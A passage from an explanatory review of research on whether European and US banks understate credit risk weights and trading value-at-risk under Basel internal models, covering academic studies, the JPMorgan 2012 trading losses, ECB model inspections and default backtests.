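*Do European banks manipulate risk weights?* (Barucci and Milani, 2018) used better data on what banks owned. Before the European Central Bank took over supervision of large banks in 2014, it and the European Banking Authority (EBA) examined banks' books and published the results. Barucci and Milani took the 2013 figures for 121 banks and calculated density only for loans that were not in default. They had separate figures for each country where a bank lent, and for loans to companies, to households and small firms, and to financial institutions.

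A bank that used internal models for all its loans had a density about 12 percentage points lower than one that used none, after allowing for the share of loans in default. The average density was 44%. Barucci and Milani also separated the two versions of the IRB approach and found that the advanced version accounted for nearly all of the difference. The reduction was 14 points for the advanced version and a statistically insignificant 1 point for the foundation version.

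This comparison is partly misleading because Basel II has no foundation version for household loans. A bank with many mortgages under the IRB approach therefore counts as a heavy user of advanced models, and mortgages have low risk weights anyway. For company loans, which avoid this problem, full use of advanced models was associated with a density 39 points lower, compared with 23 points for foundation models. The extra reduction could come from optimistic estimates of loss given default (LGD) or from good collateral that the foundation version does not fully recognise.

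The reduction was also concentrated in the bank's home country. For full use of internal models, it was 22 points at home and a statistically insignificant 7 points abroad. It was a statistically insignificant 5 points where the supervisor had the highest score for legal protection and independence from government, and 17 points elsewhere. Barucci and Milani conclude that national supervisors were lenient with their own banks. They also think the home-country result is evidence against honest error, since banks have their best data on borrowers at home.

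But better data could also help a bank choose safer customers at home. The control for defaults does not fully rule this out, because it measures loans that have already gone bad, not how many of the remaining loans will. Risk weights at the largest German banks later rose, after the European Central Bank replaced the national supervisor, which gives some support to the leniency explanation.

Barucci and Milani's findings on capital contradict those of Mariathasan and Merrouche. Barucci and Milani found that internal models were associated with a larger reduction in density at banks with high capital ratios (17 points) than at other banks (8 points). They suggest that different periods explain the conflict, but the two studies also measure capital differently. Barucci and Milani divided capital by RWA, so lower risk weights can move a bank into the well-capitalised group. Mariathasan and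 Merrouche divided it by total assets, which internal models do not affect.

### Comparing risk weights with the stock market's view

If risk weights are accurate, banks with high density should also look risky to investors. Share prices cannot be compared with density directly, because a bank with safe assets and a lot of debt can have shares as volatile as those of a bank with risky assets and little debt. Researchers therefore estimate asset volatility, the yearly standard deviation of the return on everything the bank owns. They treat the shares as an option to buy the bank's assets by paying off its debts, and solve two equations over a one-year horizon:

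E = A × N(d₁) − D × e^(−r) × N(d₂)

σ_E = N(d₁) × (A/E) × σ_A

where d₁ = [ln(A/D) + r + σ_A²/2] / σ_A and d₂ = d₁ − σ_A.

E is the market value of the shares, D the bank's debts, r the risk-free interest rate and σ_E the volatility of the share price. The unknowns are the value of the assets, A, and their volatility, σ_A. For a bank that is unlikely to fail, N(d₁) is close to 1, so asset volatility is roughly share volatility times E/A. If the shares are worth 8% of the assets and have a volatility of 30%, asset volatility is about 2.4%.

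Vallascas and Hagendorff (2013), in *The Risk Sensitivity of Capital Requirements*, applied this method to 246 large banks in 41 countries from 2000 to 2010. They split the observations at the median asset volatility. Volatility averaged 2.1% in the lower half and 6.2% in the upper half, while density was 60.1% and 69.9% respectively. With a minimum requirement of 8% of RWA, the safer banks had to hold capital equal to 4.8% of assets and the riskier banks 5.6%. Tripling asset volatility therefore raised the requirement by less than 0.8 percentage points, although keeping the risk of failure constant would take roughly three times the capital.

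In regressions with further controls, the link between density and asset volatility was weaker still. A rise of 5 points in asset volatility added less than 0.2 of required capital per 100 of assets. For banks that later needed government money to rebuild their capital, most of the estimates for 2000 to 2007 show no significant link.

These results are mainly evidence about fixed weights, since only 401 of the 2,272 observations come from banks that had adopted Basel II. Capital requirements were more sensitive to risk under the IRB approach. Vallascas and Hagendorff estimated that a 5-point rise in volatility then added 0.70 points of capital with a minimum ratio of 13%, or about 0.43 with a minimum of 8%. But this improvement came entirely from lower requirements for safe banks. Adopters with an asset volatility of 1% reported lower density than under Basel I, while those at 5% did not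 report higher density.

### Evidence that internal models carry information

Korsgaard (2019) argues in *Risk and Risk Weights*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, that earlier researchers underestimated the link because of their choice of controls. Vallascas and Hagendorff controlled for profitability and sources of funding, which depend on how risky a bank's assets are, and for the previous year's density. Density changes slowly, so last year's figure contains most of the effect of lasting differences in risk. The numbers are compatible with this criticism. The simple split at the median implies that density rises by 2.4 points for each point of asset volatility, but the regressions imply less than 0.5.

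Korsgaard used data on 114 listed European banks from 2008 to 2018 and left out these controls. Banks with more volatile assets clearly had higher density. The link was tighter among banks using internal models, where asset volatility explained 37% of the differences in average density, compared with 23% under the standardised approach. It was also strongest in the last three years, which doesn't fit well with the idea that banks gradually learned to game their models, although supervision had become stricter by then. At the same level of volatility, banks using internal models had densities about 6 points lower than those using the standardised approach.

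The newest study, *The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights* (Bruno, Corielli and colleagues, 2026), examines when the link appears. It covers 43 large listed European banks from 2008 to 2014, and the researchers collected by hand the share of each bank's loans that internal models covered. The table gives the estimated rise in density, in percentage points, for each additional point of asset volatility.

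| Group | Rise in density | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| All banks | 1.9 | Not significant |
| Banks without internal models | −0.6 | Not significant |
| Banks with internal models | 4.2 | 5% level |
| IRB banks in the lowest quarter by capital ratio in 2008 | 5.0 | 10% level |
| IRB banks in the lowest tenth | 8.9 | 5% level |
| IRB banks in 2008 and 2009 | 5.8 | 1% level |

The link also depended on how widely a bank used its models. Among IRB banks, it was significant at the 10% level only where internal models covered more than about 43% of a bank's credit exposures, or where advanced models covered more than about 26%. Nearly nine in ten observations met each condition. The type of loan mattered more. Using advanced models for company loans strengthened the link, while using them for household loans weakened it. For a bank with average coverage of household loans (76%),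 the link became significant at the 5% level once advanced models covered about 47% of its company loans. For a bank with average coverage of company loans, the link disappeared when advanced models covered more than about 85% of its household loans.

Bruno and colleagues attribute this to the information the models use. Models for company loans use details about each borrower, which investors also care about, while models for household loans sort borrowers into large pools and rely more on past experience.

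They also compared density with the EBA's 2014 stress test, which estimated how much capital each bank would lose in a severe recession. Among 38 banks, those with higher density tended to have larger capital shortfalls, but only if they used internal models. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with share prices, because the stress test used risk-weighted assets to calculate the shortfall.

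### What a link with market risk can establish

These findings are consistent with the evidence of understatement. If every bank reported four-fifths of its true risk weights, density would still be highest at the riskiest banks. Bruno and colleagues make the same point, and they estimate density at about 42% for IRB banks and 58% for the others at average asset volatility. In the German loan records, models similarly ranked borrowers fairly well but set PDs too low.

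Bruno and colleagues' result for weakly capitalised banks rests on only about four banks, the lowest tenth of 43. They also sorted banks by capital divided by RWA in 2008, when many already used internal models, so a bank that had understated its risk may have ended up in the better-capitalised group. Without these problems, the result would be more of a challenge, because understatement that was worst at weakly capitalised banks should have weakened the link there.

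The link between density and asset volatility has two weaknesses. First, it comes from comparing different banks, not from following the same bank over time, and the main estimates do not adjust for differences between countries, which alone explain 77% of the variation in density. Any other difference between Swedish and Italian banks, for example, could contribute to the link. Second, capital rules may produce some of the link by themselves. A bank with low density needs less equity, and asset volatility is roughly share volatility multiplied by equity over assets. Understated risk weights will therefore lead to a low estimate of asset volatility, unless investors notice that the bank is undercapitalised and its shares become more volatile. In Korsgaard's data, share volatility alone had no clear relation to density.

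Korsgaard found that the part of asset volatility predictable from a bank's loan losses was also related to density, if anything more strongly. Density therefore seems to reflect some real credit risk. Bruno and colleagues also cite Barakova and Palvia (2014), who found that internal risk estimates matched accounting measures of credit risk better than Basel I weights did.

Korsgaard's comparison with later loan losses is less favourable to internal models. The table shows how many percentage points each measure added to the share of the variation in loan losses that a simple equation could explain.

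| Measure | IRB banks, one year ahead | IRB banks, three years ahead | Standardised banks, one year ahead | Standardised banks, three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk density | 5.6 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 20.9 |
| Asset volatility | 23.0 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 11.3 |

Fixed weights predicted losses better than the banks' own models did, and at IRB banks asset volatility was a much better guide than average risk weights. The cause may have been poor models rather than concealment. But banks were supposed to know more than outsiders, and their average risk weights did not reflect much of what investors could detect.

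### Why densities converged

Böhnke, Ongena and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Roots of Internal Credit Risk Models*, found that risk-weight densities fell and became less varied among 52 listed IRB banks in 14 European countries. The average fell from 49.8% in 2007 to 35.5% in 2019, and the standard deviation from 18.7 to 13.2 percentage points. Internal models should have made densities more varied, because they distinguish between borrowers whom fixed weights treat alike.

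The narrowing mostly reflects the fall in the average density. If every bank's density had fallen by the same proportion as the average, the standard deviation would have fallen to 13.3. Banks remained about as different as before relative to the average, so the size of the fall in the average needs more explanation than the narrowing does.

Böhnke and colleagues reported in a 2022 version of their paper that bank size, losses, country risk and the date of adoption did not fully explain the convergence. Densities fell most in risky countries and in those with lax regulation, but held steady or rose under strict supervision. The supervision result agrees with the findings of Mariathasan and Merrouche and of Barucci and Milani. Some of the fall may be harmless, because European banks also built up large deposits at central banks in these years, and such deposits usually carry a risk weight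 of zero.

### Did internal models come too late to cause the 2008 crisis?

The Institute of International Finance, a trade association of large banks and other financial firms, argued that internal models cannot have caused the crisis because most banks began using them only in 2008, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a British free-market think tank. The association added that average RWA at major global banks had risen since then, which it took as a sign of greater caution.

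The argument about timing is largely right about lending. Banks made the loans that failed in the crisis before 2007, under fixed weights. Most of the Basel II adopters in Vallascas and Hagendorff's sample switched that year, slightly earlier than the association says. The weak link between density and asset volatility at banks that later needed rescuing also dates from 2000 to 2007. Internal models could still have left banks with too little capital as the losses arrived and in the years after, which is the period the studies of understatement mostly cover.

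The rise in RWA is a weaker defence. The IEA replied that an average can hide large differences between banks, and that an increase means little unless we know the right level. Even a model that understates risk will usually produce higher risk estimates in a recession, as the German models did. The IEA agreed that banks generally know their own balance sheets better than regulators do, but concluded that regulators should rely on simple leverage ratios because risk-based rules are too easy to game.

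The argument about timing also applies only to loans, since the rules had allowed internal models for trading risk a decade before the crisis.

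## Trading-risk forecasts compared with daily losses

Forecasts of trading losses are much easier to check than forecasts of default. Each day, a bank estimates how much it could lose on its tradable assets and soon learns what it actually lost, which gives about 250 comparisons a year.

### How many exceptions an honest model produces

The forecast, called value-at-risk (VaR), is the loss that the bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions per 250 trading days, or about 0.63 a quarter, however risky the bank's positions are. A bank that doubles its positions should report twice the VaR and have no more exceptions than before. Researchers can therefore judge whether a bank reported enough risk without knowing how much risk it took.

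The count also depends on luck. According to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), an accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and five or more in 10.8%. A model whose VaR covers only 97% of days averages 7.5 exceptions a year but has four or fewer in 12.8% of years. Any single cut-off that caught most inaccurate models would also reject many accurate ones, so the Committee created three zones: green for up to four exceptions in a year, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more.

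### What extra exceptions cost

The capital rule uses a ten-day VaR, which a bank may estimate directly or calculate by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of 10. Under the 1996 scale, required capital was normally three times the recent average of the ten-day VaR. The multiplier rose to 3.4 after five exceptions in a year, then in smaller steps to 3.85 after nine, and to 4 after ten or more. A bank with a one-day VaR of $50 million would have a ten-day VaR of about $158 million and would normally need $474 million of capital. Five exceptions would raise this to $538 million, and ten to $632 million.

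The Committee chose these steps to raise the capital required under a faulty model to roughly what an accurate one would require, so the surcharge is more a correction than a punishment. The table assumes that daily results are independent and normally distributed, and that supervisors apply the scale every time.

| Share of days that the VaR covers | Reported VaR (accurate = 100) | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of staying in the green zone | Average capital after surcharges (accurate = 100) |
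|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 2.5 | 89% | 100 |
| 98% | 88 | 5 | 44% | 96 |
| 97% | 81 | 7.5 | 13% | 96 |
| 96% | 75 | 10 | 3% | 95 |
| 95% | 71 | 12.5 | 0.5% | 91 |

The surcharge for exceptions does not by itself remove the incentive to understate VaR. A bank that understates its VaR by 19% has three times as many exceptions as it should, but on average still needs about 4% less capital than an honest bank. Until the exceptions build up, it needs 19% less.

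The stronger deterrent is the scrutiny that comes with the surcharge. A bank in the yellow zone has to show that its model is sound, and a supervisor who finds serious problems can withdraw permission to use it. But the supervisor can also waive the surcharge, and the Basel Committee distinguished correctable faults from sudden market volatility, which nearly all models may fail to predict. This distinction is reasonable, but it gives a bank an excuse when new capital is hardest to raise.

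### More exceptions after equity falls

For *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng collected VaR figures and exceptions by hand from the financial reports of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. The data contain 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013.

Banks had 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. The overall average of 0.54 makes the models look accurate, but it combines the crisis with calmer years in which banks overstated their trading risk. They may have done so to stay well clear of the yellow zone, as Begley and colleagues suggest. Models still based on data from more turbulent years would also have produced too few exceptions once markets calmed down. Fees and profits from trading within the day would have had the same effect if a bank counted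 them in its daily results.

The main test is whether a bank has more exceptions in the quarter after its equity falls. It controls for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks common to all of them. In the version the journal accepted, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity relative to assets led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, over twice the average.

One standard deviation is a big change, equivalent to equity falling from about 5.6% of assets to 3.4%. A bank that lost a tenth of its equity would have about 0.25 more exceptions a quarter, or one a year.

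Begley and colleagues calculate that the larger fall corresponds to understating VaR by roughly 20%. In 2008, these banks had to hold an average of $1.67 billion of capital against trading risk measured by VaR, or 4.1% of their core capital. A fifth of that is about $330 million, less than 1% of core capital, which is modest for the bank as a whole but would matter more at the banks that traded most.

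Exceptions rose strongly when equity fell, but only among banks whose VaR was above the median relative to equity in early 2006. The link was almost twice as strong after a quarter in which the bank's shares had lost at least 5%, when selling new shares would have been unattractive. Both patterns are consistent with banks trying to save capital.

Capital here means equity divided by total assets, which measures the owners' stake rather than closeness to the regulatory minimum. A fall of one standard deviation in the Tier 1 ratio led to only about 0.4 more exceptions. This could mean the owners' stake matters more than closeness to the minimum. But understating VaR also raises the Tier 1 ratio, so the comparison is inconclusive.

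### Deception or a bad crisis

The link was strongest when the financial system was under most stress. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a fall of one standard deviation in equity went with 4.35 more exceptions. When Begley and colleagues excluded the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the estimate from the full comparison was indistinguishable from zero.

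They conclude that banks' risk figures are least informative when they matter most. That holds whatever the motive was, but the timing also allows an innocent explanation. Large holdings of mortgage securities in 2007 could have both reduced a bank's equity and made its model fail, even if nobody was trying to save capital. Comparing banks within the same quarter does not control for a shock that hit some banks harder than others.

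Several checks weaken this explanation but don't rule it out. The link barely weakened after controlling for how closely each bank's shares followed the stock market and mortgage securities. It also held when the data for 2007, when many models failed to predict losses from the crisis, were excluded. It shrank by about 25% after controlling for each bank's exceptions in the previous quarter, which are a rough sign of a bad model.

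The exceptions were also concentrated in a few banks. UBS, Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse accounted for under a fifth of the observations but more than half of the exceptions. UBS had 25 in its worst quarter, which the researchers counted as 13 to limit its influence. When they analyzed each bank separately, 70% of the banks showed more exceptions when equity was lower, so the pattern extends beyond those three. However, the evidence is limited to 16 banks and one crisis.

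### The jump at five exceptions

Begley and colleagues used the penalty scale to identify a point where a bank's motive to understate risk changes but its model probably doesn't. A bank's fifth exception in a year raises its multiplier by 0.4 and prompts questions from the supervisor. The sixth raises the multiplier by only 0.1, and by then the supervisor has already asked questions.

At the start of each quarter, the researchers counted a bank's exceptions over the previous three quarters. An accurate model produces about one more exception in the fourth quarter, so a bank with three can expect to finish the year in the green zone and has good reason to report cautiously. A bank with four can expect to land in the yellow zone even if it reports honestly, so it has less to lose by reporting a low VaR.

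This comparison comes closer to isolating the motive than one by capital alone. Many things that reduce a bank's equity can also make its risk model less accurate, so banks with more and less equity may differ in both motive and model quality. Regulators set the line at five exceptions. A model with four recent exceptions is probably about as good as one with three, and luck often decides which side of the line a bank is on. If the next quarter's exceptions jump at that point, the change in incentives is a more likely cause than a sudden change in model quality.

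Exceptions jumped at the threshold, from an average of 0.50 in the next quarter for banks with two or three recent exceptions to 2.48 for banks with four to seven. Low equity was also associated with a larger increase in exceptions above the threshold than below it. The researchers found nothing meaningful when they repeated the test at other thresholds.

The sample is small, with only 24 observations in the yellow group. Exceptions also cluster, so a bank with six recent ones is probably in a more volatile market, or using a worse model, than a bank with two. In the narrowest comparison, which used 67 observations and the full set of controls, the jump was no longer statistically significant, although the difference in the effect of equity still was. The design is better than the capital comparison, but it has too little data to support the conclusion on its own.

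### Low estimates that the rules allow

Exceptions can show that a VaR was too low but not how the bank calculated it. Begley and colleagues found that reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility when a bank had less equity, which suggests that such banks used more discretion in their assumptions. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova studied the assumptions directly in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*. They recorded three modelling choices, all permitted by the rules, that 17 large banks disclosed between 2002 and 2019.

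| Choice | More conservative option | Difference in reported VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation method | Generate many random scenarios (Monte Carlo) instead of only replaying past market movements | 10% higher |
| Holding period | Scale up a one-day VaR instead of estimating ten days directly | 13% higher |
| Length of data | Use more than the required one year of past prices | 50% higher |

Banks with low equity were on average about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. Less conservative choices also seldom led to penalties. Banks using Monte Carlo methods had 57% fewer exceptions than other banks, but the other banks still averaged too few exceptions to leave the green zone in most years. Because banks overstated their trading risk in normal times, they could loosen their models without being caught, and the models then failed at the same time in the crisis.

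The three estimates are not equally reliable. Only one bank switched between the two categories of data length, so the 50% figure compares different banks and could reflect other differences between them. Banks that used longer data also had more exceptions, mainly in 2008 and 2009, when the extra data came from calm years and made the crisis look less likely. Using more data is therefore not always the cautious choice. The holding-period measure records whether a bank published only a one-day VaR, but the bank may have used a different method for its capital requirement.

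Low-equity banks could also have had an innocent reason to avoid Monte Carlo methods, which are harder to build and run. In the final version, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova's *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (2026), banks using the softer method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it. This weakens one defence of the method, that the banks using it took less risk.

Supervisors seem to have had some influence. Low-equity and high-equity banks used more similar models where there were more supervisors per bank. Mariathasan and colleagues also found that, among model changes that needed approval, low-equity banks were less likely to move to a stricter model but no more likely to obtain a looser one. They suggest that supervisors rejected some requests for looser models, but the data contain only approved changes, so the number of requests is unknown.

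A bank can make any of these choices without saying anything false. It can pick the permitted method that gives the lowest risk figure, document it fully and pass its backtest. But a bank that chooses a method for its low figure is no longer trying to measure its risk, and an outsider who checks only for false statements would miss this.

### Whether the penalties are strong enough

Sizova used similar data on 19 banks from 2002 to 2016 to test whether penalties make banks improve their models. The surcharges added at least $13 million on average to a bank's capital requirement. Because this is extra capital rather than a fine, it would cost the bank about $1 million a year at the 8-point gap between the costs of equity and debt assumed earlier. The average ten-day VaR was $152 million, and understating it by 20% would reduce required capital by about $91 million. This comparison makes the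 penalties look somewhat weaker than they are, because the $13 million average includes the roughly nine in ten quarters without a surcharge. A bank with that VaR and ten exceptions would need an extra $152 million of capital.

Exceptions did little to make banks revise their models. In one estimate, each additional exception over the past year raised the chance that a bank would revise its model in a given quarter by about 6 percentage points. In another, ten exceptions raised it by less than 2 points. Exceptions were also nearly three times as frequent in quarters when a bank revised its model, even when the new model was stricter. This may be because banks tend to revise their models when markets are turbulent, and turbulence causes exceptions under any model, though Sizova takes it as a sign that the revisions were poor.

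A change in American rules allows a somewhat better comparison. From 2013, large banks had to meet new requirements meant to capture their trading risk more fully. Relative to the other banks, their reported VaR then fell by about 43% and their exceptions more than doubled. Less trading could explain the lower VaR, but it should not have produced more exceptions.

Sizova also argues that the Basel III reforms halved the penalties, since the largest addition to the multiplier fell from 1 to 0.5. But the starting multiplier also fell by half, from 3 to 1.5, so ten exceptions still raise the multiplier by a third under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since January 2023. The current rules also require a separate test of each trading desk, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year loses the right to use its own model. For a desk whose model saves a lot of capital,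 that is a heavier penalty than the old scale imposed.

### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in 2012

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides emails, recorded calls and interviews from one case in which a bank changed its model. These are evidence of what people inside the bank were thinking, which the statistics cannot show. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for lending. It also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default.

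In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA) so that the bank would need less capital. Banks usually do this by selling risky positions, but a senior manager in London proposed getting most of the reduction by changing the models. In January the office's RWA was $40.3 billion under the bank's standard model and $20.9 billion under a model the office had developed. Meanwhile, the traders bought more derivatives, which they expected to offset the ones they already held. By the end of March the portfolio's face value had tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion.

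In January the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their internal VaR limits for four days. The bank then hurriedly approved a new VaR model for the office without the required approval from its regulator. The new model halved the portfolio's VaR and ended the breach. Nobody lowered the limit to match, so the traders could add risk without reaching it again.

The model's designer ran it by hand from spreadsheets, and errors in the calculations made the VaR too low. The bank's own reviewers had noted that the process was error-prone but approved it anyway. The bank withdrew the model in May.

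Another measure did point to large losses. It estimated that the positions held on 22 February could lose $6.3 billion over a year of severe market stress. The office's first response was to doubt the measure, and one of its risk managers wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". By the end of the year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion. The estimate was of the right order of magnitude, though the near match is partly coincidence, because the traders added billions of dollars of positions after February and the losses occurred without a severe crisis.

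The regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received routine notices of both the breach and the new model but did not ask how reported risk could fall by half overnight.

JPMorgan underestimated its risk even though it bore these losses itself. It used the low VaR both for regulatory purposes and to limit its own traders, much as the use test intends. Using the figure for both purposes did not make it accurate, and the low figure removed the limit that might have stopped the trades. Shareholders paid for the mistake, but the pressure for a lower number came from staff who had been ordered to cut RWA and were constrained by a limit. A company's exposure to losses helps keep its estimates accurate only if the people who produce them are exposed too.

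The case is weaker evidence of deliberate understatement. Analysts in the office had concluded that the old model overstated risk, and some of the new model's faults were ordinary spreadsheet errors. People may check less carefully when an error gives them the answer they hoped for. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also had to infer the traders' motives without interviewing them, because the main figures in London refused. The old model might not have prevented the losses, either. Officials at the regulator thought it would have forced the traders to reduce their risk, but the office had repeatedly broken its other limits and kept trading.

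One case also cannot show how often this happens. Investigators opened the files because the bank had lost billions, and hearings are not held when a model change lowers reported risk and no large loss follows. Sizova counted 53 model revisions that lowered capital requirements at the 19 banks, but the JPMorgan files don't show how many of those were justified.

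## What inspections and default records since 2014 show

Investigators learned how JPMorgan had changed its model only because the bank lost billions. Since 2014, supervisors in the euro area have inspected hundreds of models without waiting for a loss, and European banks now report default counts that outsiders can compare with the banks' estimates. Inspectors found many models that understated risk. The default records, however, suggest that most banks' probabilities of default (PDs) are now cautious.

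### The Targeted Review of Internal Models

When the European Central Bank (ECB) took over the supervision of large banks, it inherited models approved by national authorities that had interpreted the rules differently. In 2016 it began reviewing the models that mattered most for capital. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site inspections at 65 banks. The ECB chose which models to inspect rather than waiting for banks to request approval, and the review covered nearly every large bank that used internal models.

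Inspectors recorded more than 5,800 faults and put about 30% of them in the top two of four severity grades. For loans to households and smaller firms, 67% of inspections found at least one serious fault in the estimates of probability of default (PD), and 95% of the inspections that examined loss given default (LGD) found at least one in the LGD estimates. For loans to large companies and financial institutions, which rarely default, 96% of inspections found serious faults in the models.

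Many of these faults were not signs of dishonesty, because some banks had followed what their national supervisor used to accept and others had worked from unclear rules. But the ECB gives examples of choices that lower an estimated probability of default without any false data. Suppose a bank's portfolio grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The rules call for the average of the seven yearly rates, which is 3.1%. Several banks had instead divided all defaults by all borrowers, which produces 2.7% because it gives more weight to recent years, when there were more borrowers and lower default rates. Other banks had included customers who owed nothing and had no credit line, and who were therefore less likely to default.

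The choice of years can matter more. In another of the ECB's illustrations, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005 to 2017 but 0.8% over 2013 to 2017, a period that leaves out the financial crisis. For the earlier example loan, using the shorter period would lower the capital requirement by about 21%. The shorter period meets the rules' minimum of five years of data, but the rules also require the data to include a fair share of bad years. Inspectors made banks justify their choice of years or change it.

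The review led to 253 decisions, and 74% of them included at least one limitation, an order that usually raises a bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA) until the bank fixes the fault. Together with model changes the ECB approved during the review, these limitations raised RWA by about €275 billion, or 12% of the RWA calculated with the inspected models. The ECB dates the increase to 2018–2021. The increase amounts to €22 billion of capital at the minimum requirement of 8% of RWA. The median bank's core capital ratio fell by about half a percentage point.

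The 12% is a rough measure of how far the models had understated risk. It includes model changes that banks had requested for ordinary reasons, some of which lowered RWA. The ECB also often imposed the fixed values from the foundation version of the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach when inspectors distrusted a bank's LGD estimates but could not measure the error, and those values may have been too high or too low for that bank. The 12% leaves out banks that corrected their models before the inspectors arrived or gave up a model. Still, an average correction this large is hard to dismiss. It is about as large as the effect on capital of the 22% gap in PDs that Behn and colleagues found in Germany, although LGD accounted for much of the ECB's correction.

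Trading models did no better, with about 60% of inspections finding a serious fault in the method for calculating value-at-risk (VaR). The ECB then set additions to the capital multiplier according to the number and severity of unrepaired faults. Across 30 banks, the addition averaged 0.63 on a base of 3, which raises the requirement by 21%. Five exceptions in a year would add only 0.4. For eight of the banks, the new VaR addition was lower than the old one.

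### What drove the limitations

Beyer and Kund analysed 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended in a limitation. Many were part of the Targeted Review, so their study examines some of the same evidence more closely. The limitations required banks to hold tens of billions of euros of extra capital. Over the same years, the ECB's supervisory fines totalled €44.3 million.

A limitation that only corrects risk-weighted assets is no penalty, because the bank keeps whatever it saved before the inspection. Only the repair work, any part of the limitation beyond that correction, and the fines can deter a bank from understating risk, and the fines were tiny.

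Beyer and Kund followed 50 banks over 24 quarters and asked whether large limitations resulted from many small faults or a few grave ones. Only faults of the highest grade had a clear effect, while the number of lesser faults made no measurable difference. Each additional highest-grade fault was associated with an increase in RWA of about 0.05% of the bank's total assets, compared with an average limitation of about 1% of total assets.

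Of the faults in how banks collected and handled data, 8.4% were in the gravest category, compared with 5.7% of other faults. Banks with at least one open data fault had limitations larger by about 0.6% of total assets. Beyer and Kund conclude that supervisors should check the data first, since a model fitted to incomplete default records will be wrong however good its statistical methods are.

Poor data handling suggests carelessness more than manipulation, but a study of limitations cannot confirm this. Carelessness should make some risk estimates too high, and the study cannot detect those because supervisors impose limitations only when a model seems to understate risk. A bank may also be slower to repair a database whose errors save it capital, much as people at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office were slow to question a spreadsheet that produced the result they wanted.

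### Larger limitations at better-capitalised banks

Beyer and Kund found larger limitations at banks with more capital to spare. One percentage point more capital above the legal minimum went with a limitation larger by about 0.13% of total assets, more than a tenth of the average. If banks understated risk to escape a tight capital requirement, inspectors should have found the most understatement at banks with little capital to spare. Banks with higher loan losses, which one would expect to be weaker, also had smaller limitations.

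They offer three explanations. One is reverse causality, meaning that understatement makes a bank look well capitalised. Suppose a bank has capital of 10, and accurate models would give it RWA of 100 and a capital ratio of 10%. If its models instead produce RWA of 80, the ratio rises to 12.5%, and the bank needs a large limitation to correct it. Inspectors would then find the largest errors at banks with high ratios even if weak banks had understated the most.

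Another explanation is that a bank with more defaults has more data for estimating its PDs, so riskier banks may have better models. Beyer and Kund also suggest that supervisors use discretion, which adds noise to their decisions. Discretion can be useful because banks could learn to game a mechanical scoring rule, but it makes the size of a limitation a less precise measure of a model's error.

Their further checks do not settle the question. They found that the effect of the most serious faults did not depend on a bank's profitability or loan losses, and similar tests with other bank characteristics were inconclusive. They also used each bank's capital from the previous quarter, but a model that has understated risk for five years will have inflated that figure too.

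The comparison is mainly of each bank with itself over time, because the equation allows for lasting differences between banks. A bank's limitations tended to be larger when it had more spare capital than usual, perhaps because banks that expected a harsh inspection built up capital beforehand. The result was not statistically significant in one of the stricter checks. Few of these banks were under much pressure, since half of the observations were more than 10 percentage points above the basic minimum, although other buffers took up part of that margin.

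So the inspections don't confirm that weakly capitalised banks understate risk the most, but they are poor evidence against the idea. A better test would use each bank's capital relative to total assets, or its capital before it adopted internal models.

### Comparing estimates with defaults at 45 banks

A backtest compares PDs with later defaults, so it doesn't depend on the inspectors' judgement. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) uses reports that banks file with the European Banking Authority (EBA). The data cover loans to smaller firms at 45 banks in the European Union from 2017 to 2024. Banks sort borrowers into rating grades, each with its own PD. The study has 2,250 yearly observations of these grades, which contain about 3,700 borrowers on average.

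Overall, reported PDs were 1.5 times the actual default rate, and they exceeded it in every year. This is almost exactly the reverse of the German data for 2008 to 2012, in which IRB loans defaulted about 1.5 times as often as the banks predicted.

An average can hide banks whose estimates are too low, and one bank's caution does not protect another bank's depositors. In a typical year, the most cautious tenth of banks reported PDs at least seven times their default rates, while borrowers at the least cautious tenth defaulted at least twice as often as predicted. Casellina and colleagues therefore tested each grade separately.

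### The binomial test and correlated defaults

Even an accurate PD will sometimes be followed by too many defaults. The binomial test sets a threshold for the default rate. If the PD is accurate, the default rate should exceed this threshold in only about 5% of years:

threshold = PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) / n)

Here n is the number of borrowers in the grade. With 200 borrowers and a PD of 5%, the threshold is 7.5%, or 15 defaults. If more than 15 borrowers default, the PD fails the test.

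By this test, 13.4% of the grades had PDs that were too low, and these grades contained 16.7% of the exposures. A grade can fail by a very small margin, because the threshold moves closer to the PD as the number of borrowers grows. One grade had 9,493 borrowers, a PD of 1.54% and a default rate of 1.75%. It failed, so its €29 billion of loans counted as under-calibrated. It would have passed with a PD 0.036 percentage points higher. This grade accounts for 3.7 of the 17.2 points in the 2023 result.

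The larger problem is that the formula assumes borrowers default independently, although defaults cluster in recessions. In the study's simulations of 10,000 borrowers with a PD of 5% and a modest correlation between borrowers, the binomial test rejected an accurate PD in 37% of years instead of the intended 5%. Casellina and colleagues therefore treat 16.7% as an upper bound.

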